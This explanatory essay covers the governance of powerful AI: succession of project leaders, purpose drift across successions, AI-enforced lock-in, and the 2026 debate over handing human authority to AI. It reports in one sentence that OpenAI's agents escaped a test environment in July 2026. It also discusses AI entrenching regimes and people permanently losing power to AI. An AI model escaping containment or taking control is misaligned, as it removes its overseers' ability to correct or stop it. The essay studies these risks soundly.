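A single national project would make its leader very powerful. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It called for long-term contracts with AI companies and top priority for their supplies under the Defense Production Act. The recommendation didn't specify who would appoint or remove the program's head.

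When Franklin Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945, Harry Truman immediately gained legal authority over the Manhattan Project, but he barely knew about the atomic bomb and didn't get a full briefing on it until April 25. In the meantime, the army officers running the project carried on. In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission, created by Congress, took over from the army. Its five members were civilians whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent.

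International proposals divide control among countries. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. MacAskill and Hadshar suggested in 2025 that an international project could learn from Intelsat, the organization that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Others have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory.

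| Model | Who chooses the leader | Effect of an election in one member country |
|---|---|---|
| National project | The president, perhaps with the Senate's consent | The new president can usually replace the leader |
| Equal votes, as at CERN | Two-thirds of the member countries | Little, unless other members change sides too |
| Votes in proportion to investment, as at Intelsat | Mainly the largest investors | Potentially decisive if one country has most of the votes |

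Investment-based voting would be easier for the United States to accept, because the country would pay for most of the project and could keep most of the control. The other members would then be exposed to the results of American elections and to any gaps in American succession law. If one country holds 52% of the votes and a simple majority chooses the director, a new president of that country also takes control of the project.

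Equal votes avoid this, but they can protect a bad leader. CERN's members need a two-thirds majority both to appoint a director-general and to dismiss one. In a project with ten members, that would take seven votes, so six members couldn't remove a director whom the other four supported. Those four could also block every replacement when the director's term ended. A sensible treaty would name an interim leader in advance and require a smaller majority to suspend a director than to appoint one. But if that majority is too small, members could suspend a director for refusing them favors.

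The consortium's monopoly would remove some of the danger from competing companies, but it would also raise V, the value of taking control in the earlier formula for a plotter's choice, because no rival developer could check a leader who seized the consortium. The computers' location is another problem, since the host country's police or army could reach them first. Dividing the keys among member countries would do little to protect a model already running on those computers.

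### Agreements made before a crisis

Governments show little sign of agreeing to such a project soon. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that serious cooperation may require an AI crisis. They want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements beforehand, because decision-makers will have no time to negotiate from scratch. The core obligations would be fixed, countries could add modules to suit the crisis, and existing institutions would handle as much of the enforcement as possible. Crossing an agreed red line would trigger specific measures, such as reporting the threat.

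The paper cites an American-led draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, as an example of a ready-made agreement. The draft existed years before countries agreed in 2016 to phase down the chemicals known as HFCs. This is good evidence that early drafting saves time once countries want an agreement, but political agreement, rather than a sudden disaster, made this amendment possible.

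Wilkinson and colleagues also compare three crises. They attribute the coordinated response to the 2008 financial crisis to similar harm across the major powers, capable institutions, a clear understanding of the problem and concentrated authority. After the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, technical experts with established reputations helped Britain reform its defenses, but little changed internationally. COVID-19 was a far larger crisis, but it produced little lasting cooperation because governments disputed its origins, blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

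International cooperation during a disputed succession would probably resemble the response to COVID-19 more than the response to the 2008 financial crisis, because foreign governments might disagree about who was the rightful leader, and some would gain from a rival's paralysis. They are unlikely to let a treaty decide who controls another country's AI systems. A more realistic agreement would oblige each government to tell the others, through a channel set up in advance, which office has authority over its most dangerous systems and whether it still controls them. When Western intelligence agencies lost track of a Soviet nuclear terminal in 1991, a direct report might have reassured them, though they would have needed a way to verify it.

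A government and its AI suppliers could agree before an election on what happens if two people claim the presidency. They could adopt the same freeze as the company with two boards, and also forbid new military uses. The paper also recommends crisis powers with defined triggers, subject to democratic accountability. Who can declare the emergency matters most. If the president alone can declare an AI emergency, an incumbent could block a transfer of power using the rule Congress wrote to protect it. Congress could instead require a declaration from several officials whom the president can't dismiss, and have any emergency powers expire within days unless both houses renew them.

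## Keeping an institution's purpose without fixing it forever

An institution's purpose can drift even when every succession is lawful. For example, each president might renew the same emergency powers and widen them slightly.

### How a purpose drifts

Leaders usually have some influence over who succeeds them, and they tend to favor people who agree with them. A chief executive who reads the company's mission loosely will probably pick a deputy who is comfortable with that reading. The deputy learns the job by watching her rather than by studying what the founders meant, and later picks someone who has seen only the deputy's version of the mission.

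Power is much easier to pass on than skill. A vote, a signature or a set of credentials can transfer power. Skill includes knowing why a rule exists and when to make an exception, which a successor learns slowly, if at all. Sometimes the person who learns the skill never gets the power, as when a founder trains a deputy for years and the board then chooses another candidate.

Suppose the founder of an AI company has the safety testers report directly to the board, because a product manager once hid a bad result from her. The rule stays after she leaves, but people forget why she made it. The third chief executive sees two teams doing similar work and merges them under the head of product to save money. He has weakened the founder's purpose without rejecting it, and would be surprised to hear that he had.

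Handovers from founders seem unusually difficult. *Leading After the Founder* (2026), which draws on its authors' work as advisers, estimates that they are two to three times as likely as other changes of chief executive to lead to failure or a downturn. Founders tend to run younger companies, though, which may explain some of the gap. *Making Founder Successions Work* (2018) found that nonprofits did best when an insider took over and the founder stayed on in another role. Nearly half of the organizations whose founder had left completely said the transition would have gone better with the founder's help.

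We would expect this if skill takes longer to hand over than power. But the study measured success by revenue growth, whether the successor stayed, and the organizations' own opinions, none of which shows whether the purpose survived. A founder who stays may also keep making the decisions.

Small changes in priorities add up over many successions. If each successor keeps 95% of the previous leader's priorities, the share of the founder's priorities left after n successions is 0.95ⁿ, or about 60% after ten.

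| Share each successor keeps | After 5 successions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

AI models could drift much faster than institutions led by people, because developers use each model to help build the next. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was responsible for more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's codebase, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026). If chief executives last seven years on average, ten successions take 70 years, while ten generations of models would take just over three years if a company built a new one every four months.

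The formula applies when each leader copies the one before. If every new leader instead went back to the founder's explanations and kept 95% of those, the tenth would still share 95% of the founder's priorities. A company can therefore slow drift with little effort by recording the reasons for its rules and judging candidates against that record rather than against the last chief executive.

Real drift is uneven. Nine successors might change nothing and the tenth might discard 40% of the founder's priorities, in which case a review after the ninth would find no problem. Changes in opposite directions can also partly cancel out.

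Drift is not always bad. Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. Once there was a vaccine, the charity's leaders turned to preventing birth defects. By the arithmetic above, they had abandoned most of the founder's priorities, but continuing to raise money for a nearly solved problem would have been odd. An AI company whose founders promised to publish all its model weights might have an even better reason to change if it learned that the weights helped people build weapons.

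### Companies that foundations control

Denmark has a lot of experience with companies that outlive their founders. Industrial foundations control several of its largest firms, including Carlsberg, Maersk and Novo Nordisk. Typically the founder permanently gives a controlling stake to a foundation. The foundation has no owners, and its board must follow the charter the founder wrote.

The economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues compared these companies with others in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). Foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did. The companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Earlier work by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Danish stock market performed no worse than others.

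Founders tend to give already successful companies to foundations, which would make foundation ownership look better than it is. Low turnover among managers could also be a sign of complacency. A foundation-owned brewery that survives for a century has succeeded as a business, which is only weak evidence that a foundation could keep an AI company committed to safety when safety was expensive.

Carlsberg's foundation has changed its rules without giving up control. Its charter once required it to own most of the brewery's shares. In 2007 it obtained an amendment that let it own as little as a quarter, as long as it kept a majority of the votes. The aim was to let Carlsberg raise money for acquisitions. The public authority that supervises Danish foundations has to approve such changes.

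In October 2025 the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk wanted to replace more of the company's directors than the board would accept. The chair and six other directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's chair, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, also became chair of the company's board. This showed that such an owner can act forcefully, but it left one person leading both the company's board and the body that was supposed to oversee it.

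The Carlsberg Foundation guards against this kind of closed circle by having the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elect its directors, whereas Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. An AI company could let an outside scientific body fill some of its trustees' seats. That body's members could also drift from the company's original purpose, but they are less likely to drift in the same direction as its managers.

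### How AI could make a purpose permanent

People may eventually be able to prevent drift completely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. They begin with the causes that have ended or changed regimes in the past, and ask whether those causes would still do so once AGI exists.

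| Past source of change | Example | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government would have no outside enemies |
| Aging and death | New Soviet and Chinese leaders changed the ruling ideology | AI systems don't age, and copies survive accidents |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A group with overwhelming power could stay ahead of any rival that gained from an invention |
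| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or decline to stop it | AI systems that share the regime's goals replace the soldiers |

Researchers disagree about how much aging and death matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because ending aging would do little for most dictators, who lose power before they die, but would help the few whom nobody can remove.

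Keeping a goal unchanged depends partly on how it is stored. Suppose each copy of a written goal independently has a 1% chance of damage. If the institution keeps three copies and follows the majority, the chance that at least two are damaged is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that at least three are damaged is about 0.001%. The institution could also keep an untouched copy of its original AI system and consult it about every important decision, which would be the most extreme version of going back to the founder's own explanations.

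An AI system's goals may still shift as it learns, especially if they are spread across many habits of thought rather than concentrated in one place. An institution could guard against this by constantly testing its systems or by forbidding whole areas of inquiry. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about this part of the argument than about storage. They claim only that such an institution is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. OpenAI couldn't keep its agents inside a test environment in July 2026, so nobody could have built a reliable institution of this kind then. But if developers never learn to control AI and keep making it more powerful, people might permanently lose power to systems that nobody intended to put in charge.

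### What a leader's death can change

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken measured how much a country's economic growth depends on its individual leaders. They compared growth in the years before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents after the Second World War. As in the study of kings' natural deaths, the timing was mostly chance, so an unusual change in growth afterward probably comes from the change of leader.

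Growth changed by more than chance would explain, rising in some countries and falling in others. The effect was strongest in autocracies where leaders had few constraints, and Jones and Olken found no clear effect in democracies. In a 2009 paper they compared assassinations with failed attempts, because the difference between the two is often luck. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt.

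Most dictatorships survive a leader's natural death. That finding is compatible with these results because the same group can stay in power and govern differently. After Karimov died, Uzbekistan's new president freed some political prisoners and relaxed currency controls. Power in North Korea passed from father to son in 1994 and 2011 without an open struggle, and North Koreans remained under one of the world's harshest governments. An orderly succession can therefore preserve a bad government, and a well-designed succession rule will do so more reliably.

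A ruler with advanced AI could go further by testing each possible heir's private opinions, or by leaving behind a system that removes any heir who departs from his policies. Those policies would then change very little after his death.

### Handing trust and handing decisions to AI systems

Control can also pass from people to an AI system. This can happen without anyone signing anything, so it may have no specific date. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, distinguishes two kinds of handoff. People hand over trust when an AI system could seriously harm them if it chose to and they rely on it not to. They hand over decisions when the system decides what happens in practice, even if a person still approves each step.

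A programmer who lets a model write code without checking it for hidden flaws has handed over trust on a small scale. One who accepts nearly all of its suggestions about how to build the program has also handed over decisions. The draft compares handing over decisions on a large scale to the situation of a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. A committee could keep full legal authority over an AI system that obeyed it perfectly, and still approve whatever the system recommended.

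Trustworthiness alone isn't enough reason to hand decisions to an AI system. A nonprofit's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or resist dismissal, and still reject her because she would take the organization in a different direction. According to the draft, powerful people are likely to trust AI systems too early, while the risks are high, and hand over decisions too late, when human approval mostly slows things down.

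One reason to deliberately hand control to an AI system is to make promises believable. Two governments that don't trust each other could build a system to enforce a treaty. This would solve the commitment problem that makes rulers' concessions worthless to their rivals. It would also bind every later government to the treaty, including any that had good reasons to change it.

A commenter on the draft objects that handing over trust is too vague to be a useful idea. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but nobody says the shareholders have handed them control. The commenter would rather ask how much oversight there is and how many independent systems check one another, which is probably easier to measure. Another commenter points out that a president who makes every decision from an AI system's briefings may have handed over more than he realizes. A committee could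 test itself for this by mixing deliberately bad proposals with the system's real ones and counting how many of the bad ones it approves.

### The argument of November 2026

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that AI would take over the direction of society. He said people in the industry held this view because they thought the outcome inevitable, not because they thought it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objected in November that even hopeful versions of this future leave little room for self-determination, and that it's hard to see how most people would have consented to them.

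The dispute became public on November 25. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article relied on unnamed people who knew of the company's internal discussions. It quoted Dario Amodei's remark in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

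Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposed letting AI govern society but thought it could often complete a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. An Axios spokesperson said the outlet stood by its report.

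Amodei's rivals took similar positions. Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, worried more that people would be unable to keep control once AI systems built their own successors than that they would choose to give it up. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. These companies sell competing products, so each leader had a commercial reason to sound more committed to human control than the others.

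In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements, but thinks the AI companies have no workable plan for avoiding a handover. The only alternative he knows of that would be less bad than a handover is not building superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak has proposed using monitoring and well-behaved AI systems to keep dangerous ones in check. According to Mowshowitz, even this would require limiting how fast AI advances, and Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

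Governing differs from completing a task, but that distinction may not protect anyone for long. Drafting a budget, screening judges and deciding which banks to inspect are tasks. If AI systems did all of these and officials approved the results, AI would be making most of the government's decisions without anyone having voted to let it govern.

### Whether one person should keep control

Some people would rather leave control with one person or a small group, as long as the AI system obeys them. If many rivals each had AI that could invent weapons and improve itself, the most reckless might cause a catastrophe. Preventing that could require watching everyone, which would concentrate power anyway. Past rulers were often cruel because they were afraid, greedy or badly informed. A completely secure ruler with an honest and brilliant adviser would have fewer reasons to be cruel, could be generous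 with less risk, and might become wiser over time.

This can't be tested, because nobody has ever held power that secure. The people most likely to win it are those willing to fight for it, and the fight could make them worse. A ruler could also order the adviser to stop criticizing him.

Succession also weakens the argument. Suppose each new ruler has a 5% chance of being terrible, and a terrible ruler can never be removed. The chance that at least one of ten rulers is terrible is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A good first ruler could avoid those later risks by living forever or by leaving an AI system in charge, but then nobody could correct the ruler's mistakes.

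The argument is strongest as a warning that spreading dangerous capabilities widely can also end badly, and much weaker as a reason to let one person keep control permanently. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries. A delay would at least give people time to build checks on whoever controls the strongest systems, but it depends on governments and companies that have so far found it hard to agree.

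### Rules that allow change

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist all changes except those made through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It would protect these processes more firmly than any particular purpose. Four remedies could help, but each leaves a different problem unsolved.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs | What it misses |
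|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment by supermajority | A narrow majority rewriting the purpose | A minority can protect a mistake | Leaders who reinterpret the purpose without amending it |
| Expiry dates | Temporary powers becoming permanent by neglect | Uncertainty, and a fight at each renewal | Powers that people have come to depend on |
| Scheduled review | Slow drift that no single decision reveals | Time, and a regular opening for opponents | Sudden changes between reviews |
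| Outside removal | Leaders who choose friendly successors forever | Outsiders may have their own aims | Leaders who no longer need anyone's consent |

A supermajority works best with a delay. If changing an AI company's mission took six of nine directors in two votes held three years apart, a new chief executive couldn't push the change through while enthusiasm was briefly high. Some constitutions go further. Germany's puts human dignity and the basic principles of democracy beyond amendment. This kind of deliberate lock-in is easier to defend for principles that keep later choices open than for one founder's theory of how to develop AI.

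Expiry dates are particularly useful around a succession. The Sedition Act of 1798 made some criticism of the government a crime. Congress set it to expire on the last day of President John Adams's term, probably because his party didn't want to leave the law to an opponent. Thomas Jefferson, who succeeded Adams, never had the chance to use it. An AI company could likewise specify that special voting rights, emergency powers and any authority it has delegated to an AI system expire when the chief executive changes, unless the board renews them.

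Renewal can become automatic, however. If a hospital system has depended on an AI scheduler for ten years and nobody remembers how to do the work, the board will renew the scheduler's authority whatever a review finds. An expiry date limits an AI's authority only if the institution pays to keep an alternative working, which may mean training people for work they rarely do.

Every 20 years, New York asks its voters whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. They refused in 1977, 1997 and 2017. A review that usually changes nothing can still be worthwhile, because the people in power don't get to decide whether the question comes up. AI changes too fast to wait 20 years between reviews, or perhaps even two. Reviewers should compare current practice with the founders' recorded reasons as well as with last year's practice, or they will miss the gradual drift that reviews are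 best at finding.

Outside removal is the only one of the four that deals directly with a leader who ignores the others. It is also the easiest to abuse, since a government that can dismiss an AI company's directors could use that power to get the model it wanted. Requiring a court to find a specific breach would reduce that danger but make removal slower. Whoever can remove a leader also needs a way to enforce the decision that doesn't depend on the AI system, such as people at the data centers who can shut off the electricity, because a dismissed leader with an obedient system might refuse to leave.
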